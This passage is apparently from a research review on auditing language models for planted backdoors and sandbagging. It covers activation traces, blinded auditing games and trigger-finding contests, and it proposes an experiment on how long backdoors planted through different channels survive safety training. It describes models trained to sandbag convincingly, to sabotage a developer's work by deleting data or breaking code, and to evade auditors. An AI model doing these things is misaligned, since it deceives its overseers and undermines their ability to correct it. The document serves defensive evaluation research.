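The benchmark's models may also be easier to audit than a covert implant because all their hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measured the traces that such training leaves. The researchers ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

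δⱼ = average of [ hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before) ]

These differences suggest that fine-tuning affects more than the relevant topic. When the researchers translated them into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words related to the fine-tuning data. Adding the differences to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions made it write text resembling that data.

An investigator agent with this information and five chat exchanges identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 exchanges but no access to activations did so in 39%. The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with its pretrained base, even though the difference then included the effects of all the ordinary chat training. Chat-style fine-tuning on broad data left little or no trace.

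The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

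As expected, mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary passages to 40,000 documents about false facts made a large difference, and when the amounts were equal, the agents generally failed. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, which may explain some of the apparent gain in stealth.

Szablewski and colleagues held strength constant and got less consistent results. In eight comparisons using a tool that describes activations in words, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally easy in four. Damage from fine-tuning does not always help an auditor. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of those models, the quirk was easier to find with one simple tool in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

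These findings complicate the comparison within AuditBench, because half of the transcript data was ordinary conversation and the document data had none. The transcript-trained models may have been harder to audit partly because of this mixture. An attacker who poisons a pretraining corpus has their data diluted far more, without any effort. That could leave fainter traces than either method in the benchmark, but the results at equal strength were mixed, so this hypothesis needs testing.

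Most of this evidence concerns beliefs and habits without a narrow trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found a signal specific to triggered prompts, but in one 360-million-parameter model whose fine-tuning data were 40% poisoned.

### Discovery is a different outcome from survival

None of the 56 models went through safety training after implantation. Their only later training taught them to conceal the behaviour, and it included demonstrations to preserve it. This is nearly the reverse of a persistence test, in which later training does nothing to preserve the implant.

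Ease of discovery may not predict persistence either. Heavy training on 40,000 documents could make a behaviour both easy to find and hard to remove, while a lightly trained behaviour could be missed and then removed by safety training. Because the models are public, researchers could put all four versions of a behaviour through the same safety training and measure what remains. They would first need to account for differences in how strongly each version shows the behaviour to begin with.

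## Blinded auditing games as a test of whether an implant survives

Sheshadri and colleagues told their automated investigator that every model it examined had a planted behaviour. A developer checking a model after safety training doesn't know whether it contains an implant. A blinded auditing game can reproduce this uncertainty. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. If the first team also prepares clean models, the auditors can raise false alarms as well as miss implants.

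The published games test whether auditors can find a planted behaviour, but not whether it survives safety training. The same format could test both with some changes.

### A hidden goal and no clean models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that such games are useful because researchers know which fault they planted and can check whether the auditors found it. They can't check what an audit of an ordinary model missed, because nobody has a complete list of that model's faults.

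The game had no clean models for comparison, so it could not show how often the same teams would have accused an innocent one.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models that did not sandbag but were designed to look as if they did. A model sandbags when it hides its true abilities, for example to pass a test for dangerous skills. The planted behaviour was like a backdoor in reverse, because the sandbagging models performed badly by default and a password restored their full ability. The planters could use the password to prove that the ability was still there.

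The red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model it came from. The red team could also add distractor behaviours, harmless oddities meant to cause false alarms, but it could not train its models against detectors that read their activations.

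The blue team, also three or four people, did not know how the red team had trained the models. They could not compare the five models with one another or try to work out which public models they came from, but they could compare each with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be benign. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, and back each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

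In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
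| Oak | Sandbagger on computer-security challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the more thorough of the two sandbaggers.

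Cedar escaped detection because the red team had trained it to copy the full range of a weaker model's likely answers, so its mistakes looked like genuine ones. Prompting made detection harder because some prompts raised the scores of benign models more than Cedar's, and the auditors never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

Yew is the most instructive false alarm. Apart from the padding, it was the same model the blue team used as its trusted reference. The padding made it look larger, so the team expected it to perform better and took its weak performance as a sign of an implant.

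Probes of the models' activations did better. They gave Cedar consistently high deception scores, but they also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

An earlier practice game suggests how much the distractors mattered. Its benign models had no distractors, and the blue team did not accuse any of these models, although it caught only one of the two sandbaggers.

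### Removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it

The most effective method in the second phase was to train a model on a single correct solution to a test problem and see how much its score on that test rose. Cedar improved so much, on so many tests, that the blue team changed its mind. The team did not have time to try this on Oak's security challenges. The researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password.

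Benign models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a science test, which kept the team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they test for dangerous abilities, rather than rely on detecting it. Removal works if the training leaves no model underperforming, while detection also requires developers to explain why a model improved.

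This advice carries over poorly to backdoors. A sandbagging model underperforms on ordinary test questions, so training it on a correct answer directly opposes the behaviour. Safety training without the trigger usually doesn't directly oppose a backdoor. Even for sandbagging, the effect depended on the training task. Training Oak on other tasks did not change its performance on the security challenges.

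The winning rule also distorted the probabilities. Taylor and colleagues think that the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet the 90% and 50% thresholds, and two of its final answers were exactly 49%. A better rule would reward honest probabilities. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared errors:

B = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the auditors give that model i has the planted behaviour, and yᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The blue team's overall probabilities score 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, both worse than answering 50% every time, although a team playing under this rule would have answered differently.

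### A laboratory's test of its own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) used a game to test how Anthropic audits its own models before release. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The sabotage appeared mainly on Anthropic's own work, so it resembled a backdoor with a very broad trigger. The researchers did not train the models to hide the sabotage from auditors.

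The game also had two benign models. The first was the starting model for all the others. The second was close to a sham control, because its only extra training was on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

An automated agent first held about 2,100 test conversations with normal audit settings. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

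Without the researcher, the agent would have caught only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its overall report on the other two saboteurs left them out, and averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Five correct answers from one auditor are limited evidence. Someone who is right about each model 55% of the time would get all five right about one time in 20. The saboteurs also did not try to conceal their work, so the audit met a minimum standard, but the result is little evidence of how it would perform against a careful attacker.

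The benign models were essential. Both generally behaved worse than the released version of Claude. If the researchers had used the released version as their clean model, average misbehaviour scores alone would have exposed every saboteur. The audit would have looked more effective than it was, because part of what it detected would have been a side effect of extra training.

### Contests to find a hidden trigger

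Games with a few professional auditors give few results. Public contests attract more entrants but usually set a narrower task. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The organisers had poisoned each version's preference data so that a different secret trigger made each one answer harmful requests.

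Teams knew that all five models had backdoors and what the backdoors did. For each model, they had to submit a short piece of text that, when added to any question, made the model's answer as harmful as possible. The organisers added each submission to 2,300 private questions and scored the answers with a reward model that gives harmful answers low rewards. A team's score was the sum of its average rewards on the five models, so lower was better.

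The models scored 12.0 without added text and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, which covers 91% of the distance between those two figures. The second covered 84%, the third 65%, and the bottom five less than a quarter each. One team recovered one of the planted triggers exactly, and another except for its last character.

All five models in the contest came from the same original, so the two leading teams looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between models. A developer with only one suspect model could not do this, so Taylor and colleagues later banned such comparisons.

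The winning team also found a text that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made one model's answers more harmful than the trigger did. That text exposes a weakness in the model, but it does not show whether the original backdoor is still there. Hughes and colleagues saw the same problem in their large collection of backdoored models. Three search methods that adjust a prompt step by step found general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

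A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street in 2026 was harder. It offered three models with hidden triggers and an easier one for practice. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies each of the three as a version of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people solved the practice model and three fully solved one of the large ones. Nobody fully solved the other two.

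Jane Street also reported several false discoveries, including unexpected German text from one model. Such false leads can be convincing. In one of tushard's, certain harmless opening lines repeatedly made a model write less secure code while very similar lines did not, but this was not the planted backdoor. Another promising lead failed when the same prompt produced the same effect in a second model.

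### Changing the game to test persistence

A game about persistence needs three groups. Planters insert the implants, a neutral party runs the safety training, and auditors examine the resulting models.

The neutral party first draws a random trigger for each implant and fixes the target behaviour. The planters then insert the backdoor through fine-tuning data, training updates or pretraining text. The neutral party checks that each implant meets the common stealth budget and has about the same starting strength. It then applies identical safety training to every model, including the clean ones, and gives each a random name. The auditors know neither the channel nor whether a given model has an implant. They should not know how many implants there are either, because a team that knew the number could work out the last few answers by elimination.

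If each channel has its own team, a difference between channels could just reflect a difference in the teams' skill. Each team should therefore plant backdoors through every channel, in an order that varies between teams so that practice does not favour any one channel.

An auditor who could compare a model's weights with a public original might see at once whether the difference came from fine-tuning or from a separate pretraining run. The neutral party can keep the auditors blind to the channel by building all the models from its own private pretraining runs and withholding the earlier checkpoints.

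Withholding checkpoints from auditors also removes a real difference between the channels. A developer who suspects the fine-tuning data can compare the finished model with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. If the implant came from pretraining text, that checkpoint already contains it and can't serve as a clean reference. A second group of auditors could receive this checkpoint to measure how much it helps in each channel.

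*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) uses a simpler format, in which the blue team receives two models and has to say which one the red team poisoned. Guessing is right half the time, so results can be compared with that baseline without first agreeing on how much suspicion counts as a detection. But the blue team knows that one of the two models is poisoned, whereas a developer normally has a single model and doesn't know whether it is.

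### Clean models and sham controls

Each channel needs its own sham control. For corpus poisoning, the control is a model pretrained with the same number of harmless documents in place of the crafted ones. For fine-tuning, it is a model trained on the same number of harmless examples. For update tampering, it is a model to which a participant adds a harmless change of the same size, on the same schedule. Clean models undergo none of these steps.

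Auditors are detecting the implant if they flag implanted models more often than sham controls, and they are detecting the extra training if they flag sham controls more often than clean models. Suppose they flag 9 of 12 implanted models, 8 of 12 sham controls and 3 of 12 clean models. They flag the harmlessly altered models almost as often as the implanted ones, so they have mostly learned to recognise that someone altered the model. The audit would look useful if the clean models were the only controls.

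Some of the controls should also have distractor behaviours like those of Baobab and Maple. Some of the implanted models should have them too, as Oak did, because otherwise the auditors could treat any oddity as proof that a model has no implant.

The controls help to judge a proposed trigger too. After the auditors have committed to their answers, the neutral party can add the trigger they propose, δ′, to the same test prompts for the implanted model M and its sham control M₀, and calculate

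G(δ′) = ASR(M, δ′) − ASR(M₀, δ′)

If the proposed trigger works on 90% of prompts in the implanted model and 85% in the control, G is only five percentage points, and the auditors have probably found a general jailbreak. If the control rate is 5% instead, they have found something specific to the implant, even if it is not the exact trigger.

### Whether the implant fires and whether auditors find it

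The game produces two separate results for each implanted model. The first is the attack success rate (ASR), which shows whether the implant still fires. Anyone who knows the trigger can measure it, so the planters give their triggers to the neutral party, which tests every model, including the controls. The second is the auditors' report, which shows whether someone without the trigger can find the implant.

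| | Auditors find it | Auditors miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger still works | The implant survived, but an audit can catch it | The implant survived and is hidden |
| Trigger no longer works | Traces remain, or the auditors guessed correctly | Safety training may have removed the implant |

The top right cell is the most dangerous for a developer, and without the trigger it looks the same as the bottom right one, so an audit that finds nothing does not show that safety training removed the implant. For example, after 160 person-hours, the blue team judged Cedar the safest of the five models, even though Cedar was sandbagging on most of its tests.

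A calculation shows how much a failed search is worth. Suppose that implants survive safety training half the time, and that auditors find 40% of those that survive and never report one that is gone. If the auditors find nothing, the probability that the implant survived is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

The search has lowered the probability from 50% to 37.5%. Testing with the real trigger is much more informative. If none of 300 triggered prompts produces the target behaviour, the true ASR is very probably below 1%. That result still does not rule out a dormant backdoor, which a relearning test could reveal. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that defenders cannot be certain a model is clean after trying to remove a backdoor.

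Safety training can also affect the two results differently. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training stopped models from misbehaving when the trigger was absent but left the real trigger fully effective. Auditors who might have noticed the accidental misbehaviour would have lost that clue. To measure this effect, one group of auditors could examine the models before safety training and a different group afterwards.

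The neutral party should also score the auditors separately on whether they detect tampering, name the target behaviour and identify the trigger. A team might detect tampering without naming the behaviour, or name the behaviour but not the trigger. A developer could act on any of these findings, by rejecting the model, monitoring for the behaviour or blocking the trigger.

### What a flag is worth

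Suppose that, after safety training, auditors flag 9 of 12 models whose implants still fire and 3 of 12 clean ones. The likelihood ratio compares how often they flag the two kinds of model:

LR = (9/12) / (3/12) = 3

A flag therefore triples the odds that a model has a working implant. If the auditors do not flag a model, the ratio is (3/12) / (9/12), or one third, which divides the odds by three. The resulting probability depends on how common implants are:

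| Share of models with a working implant | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In the game, half the models have implants, and 25% of flags are false alarms. If only one model in 100 had an implant, about 97% of flags would be false alarms.

With so few models, the ratio itself is very uncertain. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

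√(1/9 − 1/12 + 1/3 − 1/12) ≈ 0.53

and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 8.4. If 10% of models had implants, a flag could therefore mean a probability anywhere from 11% to 48%. The auditors are probably doing better than chance, but the game cannot show whether their flags are almost worthless or fairly strong evidence.

This calculation also assumes that the 24 judgements are independent. If one team made them all under the same mistaken belief, such as that a common writing habit is a sign of tampering, the judgements would not be independent and the real uncertainty would be larger. Splitting the 12 implants across three channels leaves only four in each. If auditors found all four in one channel and two of four in another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 43% of the time even if the channels were equally easy to audit.

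### How planted implants differ from real ones

Games have an advantage over fixed collections of models because the planters can adapt to their opponents. Taylor and colleagues' red team guessed which methods the auditors would use and chose its models, tests and distractors to defeat those methods. A researcher building a benchmark alone may not think of padding a small model to make it look like a large one that performs poorly.

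But planters in a game cooperate with the people studying them. They follow a stealth budget, reveal the trigger at the end and stop when their time runs out. An intruder could spend months on one implant and use techniques that the rules forbid, such as training it to evade activation detectors. In these respects, a game can make implants look easier to find than they would be in practice.

In other respects, planters in a game have more freedom than a real intruder. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly and could check the finished models. Someone who plants text on the public web cannot test the model that a company eventually trains on it. To imitate this, planters in a game about persistence should have no access to the models after insertion and should not know the details of the safety training in advance.

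The auditors' situation is also artificial, because they know that someone has probably planted something, which makes them search harder and accuse more readily. Taylor and colleagues' blue team gave all three benign models a probability above 90% in the first phase. A developer who has checked 50 models and found nothing may search less carefully, miss more implants and raise fewer false alarms. Including a few rounds with no implants, without telling the auditors which ones, would reduce this difference.

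The rules that make a comparison fair also limit what the planters can do. With a fixed target behaviour and random triggers, the game tests the channel itself. If planters could choose the behaviour and the triggers, it would test the best attack a team can mount through each channel, which is closer to the real threat but harder to interpret. Running the two versions as separate rounds would keep their results distinct.

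### Running the same game again

Human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answers. Taylor and colleagues tried several more methods after their game ended, including adding noise to the models' weights, but they warn that when auditors who know the answers succeed with a method, this is weak evidence that it would have worked for auditors who did not. They had one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games, so they could not estimate detection rates. Anthropic adds that auditors differ in skill and that it is nearly impossible to find enough experts for reliable statistics.

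Anthropic uses AI agents as auditors. Developers can run many copies from the same starting state, with no memory of earlier attempts, and measure how often they succeed with and without a particular tool, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. In Marks and colleagues' game, Anthropic's agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were key to success.

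Agents are an imperfect substitute for people. Anthropic developed and tested its agent on the same game, so the results may be too optimistic. The agent also failed in ways that a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. An agent built on a newer model might have seen a published solution during training, so the neutral party should keep the models and triggers secret for as long as it wants to reuse them.

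Reese and colleagues' programme shows how to run a blinded test. Teams submitted their detection software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it without network access on models the teams never saw. This prevented people from inspecting the test models by hand and allowed many detectors to be scored against the same hidden answers. The programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, but only 194 were in the rounds for large language models.

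A persistence game could combine the two approaches by having human auditors examine the models once, before anyone reveals the answers, and having agents examine the same models many times. If the agents tended to catch and miss the same implants as the people, researchers could rely on agents with more confidence in later comparisons of channels. This is worth checking first because Treutlein and colleagues' agent alone would have missed two of the three saboteurs that a person found with its help.

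## A full matched-channel experiment, worked through

Nobody has yet run an experiment that fairly compares all three channels, so this section proposes one. Its numbers are starting points, and a pilot study would probably change some of them.

The experimenters would train 96 copies of one small open model. Sixty would receive a backdoor through pretraining text, tampered updates or fine-tuning data, and the other 36 would be controls. Every copy would then go through the same safety training while the experimenters tracked how often the trigger still worked.

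### The behaviour and the model

The target behaviour is switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues suggest it as a common benchmark for poisoning research because researchers can score it objectively and the score depends little on how capable the model is. Researchers can also measure it before safety training begins, unlike a backdoor for harmful requests.

The drawback is that ordinary safety training has little to do with the choice of language, so the implants might hardly fade. Training that directly rewards English answers to German questions has the opposite problem, since it nearly removed the behaviour in Souly and colleagues' tests. The safety data should therefore contain no German and no instructions about language. The experiment could not rank the channels if every implant stayed near 100% or fell to zero, so the pilot should find a length of safety training that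 leaves a typical implant working on about half of triggered prompts.

A suitable model is the smallest OLMo 2, with about 1.5 billion parameters. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) lists it among the models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so experimenters can resume training from one of these. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, released software for doing this with OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. A later repetition could use the 7-billion-parameter versions. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), their developers also published checkpoints after each stage of post-training, and the clean control could be checked against these.

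Even if the implant is harmless, the experimenters would keep the crafted documents and the backdoored models on isolated machines, because documents that leaked onto the web could end up in another developer's pretraining corpus. Zhan and colleagues likewise plan not to release their backdoored models. The experimenters would publish the measurements, the analysis code and the control models. Outside researchers could still check the results by submitting tests for the experimenters to run.

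### Separating the channel from its timing

Corpus poison normally enters a model long before fine-tuning poison does, so a simple comparison between them varies both the channel and the timing. Existing results do not show whether poison has more effect when it comes earlier or later. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint statistical watermarks to training text throughout pretraining and found the later ones easier to detect, which suggests that later data affect the model more. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, however, a small number of poisoned examples created a backdoor when they came first but not when they came last. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

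The experiment therefore needs to test which channel produces the most persistent backdoor when each is used at its usual time, as a real attacker would use it. It also needs to test which does so when all are used at the same time.

Update tampering makes the equal-timing question answerable, because it can happen during pretraining or during fine-tuning. Data poisoning can also happen at either time, although it goes by a different name in each. Crossing the two methods with the two times gives four groups:

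| | Early (pretraining) | Late (chat fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corpus poisoning | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
| Update tampering | Tampered pretraining updates | Tampered fine-tuning updates |

Statisticians call this a factorial design. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, explains its advantage over changing one factor at a time, which cannot reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. Write D for the average final ASR with data poisoning and T for the average with update tampering. Then

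channel effect = ½ [ (T_early − D_early) + (T_late − D_late) ]

timing effect = ½ [ (D_late − D_early) + (T_late − T_early) ]

interaction = (T_late − D_late) − (T_early − D_early)

Three sets of invented results show why all four groups are needed:

| D early | T early | D late | T late | Channel effect | Timing effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 65% | 70% | 5 | 25 | 0 |
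| 40% | 65% | 45% | 70% | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 15 | 15 | 30 |

In every row, corpus poisoning ends at 40% and tampering during fine-tuning ends at 70%. A team that ran only those two groups would see the same 30-point gap but could not tell whether it came mainly from timing, the channel, or one particular combination of the two.

The timing effect is harder to isolate than the channel effect because pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in learning rate and data format. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia at its original learning rates instead of at one fixed rate, the earliest results were noisier. The channel effect avoids this problem because it compares methods within the same stage. An extra group that received web-style documents during fine-tuning would help separate timing from format.

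Early update tampering is the riskiest part of the plan. Ersoy and colleagues tested their attack only during fine-tuning, and a comparable change to the weights might not survive billions of tokens of pretraining. If this method produced no acceptable implant, the experiment could still compare the two late groups, but it could not fully separate the effect of the channel from the effect of timing.

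### Why natural timing needs its own group

In the four groups above, the experimenters match the strength of the implants just before safety training, so an early implant has to start out stronger to make up for what it loses during the rest of pretraining. This is right for the equal-timing question, but it hides that loss, which would put a real corpus poisoner at a disadvantage.

To answer the natural-timing question, the experiment compares a fifth group with the two late groups. Models in the fifth group receive corpus poison matched to the late implants immediately after insertion, and the implant then fades as it would in practice. Late tampering represents the tampering channel in this comparison because the published language-model attack took place during fine-tuning.

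| Group | Point at which strength is matched | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | Before safety training | 12 |
| Corpus poisoning, natural timing | After insertion | 12 |
| Tampered pretraining updates | Before safety training | 12 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Before safety training | 12 |
| Tampered fine-tuning updates | Before safety training | 12 |
| Clean control | No implant | 12 |
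| Sham controls, six for each method and time | No implant | 24 |

### Building the models in blocks

The experimenters would divide the models into 12 blocks. Each block would have its own random trigger and its own random order for all the training data, shared by every model in the block. Krishnamachari recommends this kind of blocking because it stops chance differences in conditions from looking like treatment effects. For example, if one trigger happens to be easy to learn, every channel in that block benefits.

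All models start from the same public checkpoint and train on another 20 billion tokens of pretraining text. Early implants enter during the first 2 billion, which leaves 18 billion clean tokens afterwards. The models then learn to chat from the same fine-tuning examples, and late implants enter during this stage. Every run uses the same simulated network of participants, even when nobody tampers with the updates, so that the software does not differ between channels.

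### Calibrating the implants

In the pilot, the experimenters try several doses for each combination of method and time and choose the one that gives an ASR of about 90% before safety training, which leaves room to see differences in both directions. They also fix the schedule of each insertion in advance, because gradual tampering survived safety training in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment and sudden tampering did not.

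ASR alone is too coarse a measure of strength, but the loss on a fixed target output does not suit this behaviour, because a model can switch to German in countless different words. A better measure compares two continuations of each test prompt xᵢ: the original English text eᵢ and its German translation gᵢ. With δ as the trigger and M(y | x) as the probability that model M gives to text y after prompt x,

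S(M) = average over i of [ log M(gᵢ | xᵢ ⊕ δ) − log M(eᵢ | xᵢ ⊕ δ) ]

Subtracting the sham control's score removes most of the effect of how predictable each text is. The remainder is roughly how far the implant has raised the log-odds of answering in German. Success rates of 90% and 95% differ by about 0.75 on this scale, and so do rates of 99% and about 99.5%.

Two groups count as matched if their average strengths differ by less than 0.7, a factor of two in the odds. Krishnamachari's equivalence test requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the chosen margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one. The same test applies to the stealth budget's limits on changed behaviour and detection.

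A fixed dose is safer than one adjusted while each model trains, even though it leaves more variation in backdoor strength. Adjusting the dose would give models that learn the backdoor slowly a larger share of their poison late in the insertion period, and the schedule of poisoning can change how fast a backdoor fades. Bordt and Pawelczyk used an adjusted dose for harmless facts. They tested the model on the facts every 1,000 steps and changed how often they appeared, and the final score was 0.05 against a target of 0.08.

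### Freezing the models and applying safety training

Once the implants are in place, the experimenters freeze every model. They save its weights, give it a random name and discard the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which could carry traces of the insertion into the next stage. Nobody may adjust an implant after this point. The people who run the safety training and score the answers do not know which group a model belongs to.

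Safety training then consists of 2,000 updates on helpful and safe answers, followed by 1,000 updates of DPO. Every group gets the same data, batch size, learning rates and optimiser. Groups in the same block also see the data in the same order. The order differs between blocks because a result that appeared with only one order would be of little use.

The experimenters test each model before safety training, then after 25, 50 and 100 training updates, and every 200 updates after that. Each test uses 500 prompts with the trigger, 500 without it and 500 with a phrase that resembles the trigger. The model gets one attempt per prompt.

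### The training run is the unit of replication

A model that answers 500 prompts still counts as one observation. Its answers all depend on the same training run, so a lucky or unlucky run affects every one of them. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting such answers as independent.

If σ is the standard deviation between runs, p the average success rate, m the number of prompts per model and n the number of models, the standard error of a group's average ASR is

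SE = √( [ σ² + p(1 − p)/m ] / n )

With σ = 15 percentage points, p = 50%, 500 prompts and nine models, the standard error is 5.1 points. Ten times as many prompts would lower it only to 5.0. Treating the 4,500 answers as independent would wrongly give 0.75 points. A chance gap of five points between two such groups would then look like overwhelming evidence, because it would be calculated as 4.7 standard errors when the correct figure is 0.7.

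*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how misleading it can be to compare small groups of training runs. The researchers trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with identical settings but different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). The test covered the whole course of training, and points along one learning curve are not independent, which may partly explain the very low p-value.

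### How many runs each group needs

To compare two groups, the number of runs needed in each is approximately

n = 2 (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, α is the accepted rate of false positives and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If σ is 15 points and Δ is 20 points,

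n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 20² ≈ 8.8

so each group needs nine runs. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number.

The natural-timing question involves three pairwise comparisons, one for each pair of channels, which increases the probability of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides α by three, which raises the first z value to 2.39.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per group, one comparison | Runs per group, three comparisons |
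|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15 points | 9 | 12 |
| 10 points | 15 points | 36 | 48 |
| 20 points | 30 points | 36 | 48 |

The proposal uses 12 runs per group. With groups this small, an exact calculation gives one or two more runs than the formula, but blocking should more than make up for that if models in the same block tend to have similar results. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, blocking halves the number of runs the formula gives.

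Hu and colleagues' results give some support to the assumed standard deviation of 15 points. With their more successful trigger, the three 4-billion-parameter models produced the malicious command in 37% to 62% of single attempts at the end of training. The reported averages imply a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the figure for their 1.7-billion-parameter models is about the same. If a prompt instead counts as a success when any of 32 attempts works, the standard deviations are about 4 points for the larger models and 30 for the smaller ones, so the choice of measure can greatly change how many runs are needed.

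Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and language switching may vary more or less than running a command. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) advises researchers to set the number of runs according to the variance they observe. The experimenters should do this after the pilot and before comparing any channels.

The formula also assumes that results are roughly bell-shaped. They might not be if some implants vanish while others survive almost intact, since the group's results would then cluster near 0% and 100%. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that departures from a test's assumptions can make its error rates inaccurate. A permutation test is safer here. It shuffles the group labels within each block many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much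 as the real ones.

The factorial design uses the same models to estimate more than one effect. The test for the channel effect compares all 24 models with tampered updates to all 24 in the matched data-poisoning groups, which gives it 80% power to detect a difference of about 12 points in a single test. With 12 models per group, an interaction would have to be about 24 points to be detected with the same power, so the experiment could miss a moderate one.

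### Reporting the whole decay curve

The main outcome should be a single number that the experimenters choose in advance, so that they cannot pick whichever point on the curve looks best. A sensible choice is the average ASR over the last three tests. Averaging helps because ASR does not fall smoothly; it fluctuated during supervised training in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

The full curves still matter because two backdoors' curves can cross, and a backdoor can disappear and later return. Souly and colleagues report that one backdoor's ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. Much of the decline would then come early, so the proposal includes three tests in the first 100 updates.

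The experimenters should plot each model's curve as well as the group average. An average of 50% could mean that every implant works half the time, or that half the implants always work and the rest are gone. A developer would need to respond differently in each case, because a few test prompts containing the right trigger would expose every implant in the first case but reveal nothing in half the models in the second.

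### Models that miss the calibration target

Some models will turn out weaker or stronger than intended. Discarding them and training replacements until every model in the comparison has the right strength can create a difference between channels where none exists.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all corpus-poisoned models take up the implant easily and finish safety training with an ASR of 70%, while the other half resist it and finish at 30%. Their true average is 50%. If the resistant models miss the target and the experimenters discard them, the average rises to 70%. If all the models with poisoned fine-tuning data hit the target and average 50%, discarding alone creates a 20-point gap, the size the experiment is meant to detect.

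The main analysis should therefore include every model at its assigned dose, and a second analysis can adjust for measured strength. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write their exclusion rules before the experiment, never to exclude a run because of its outcome, and to report results with and without exclusions. A hardware failure is a fair reason to exclude a model, but a sudden jump in the training loss may not be. Tampering could have caused the jump, and excluding the model would then hide an attack that a developer would have noticed.

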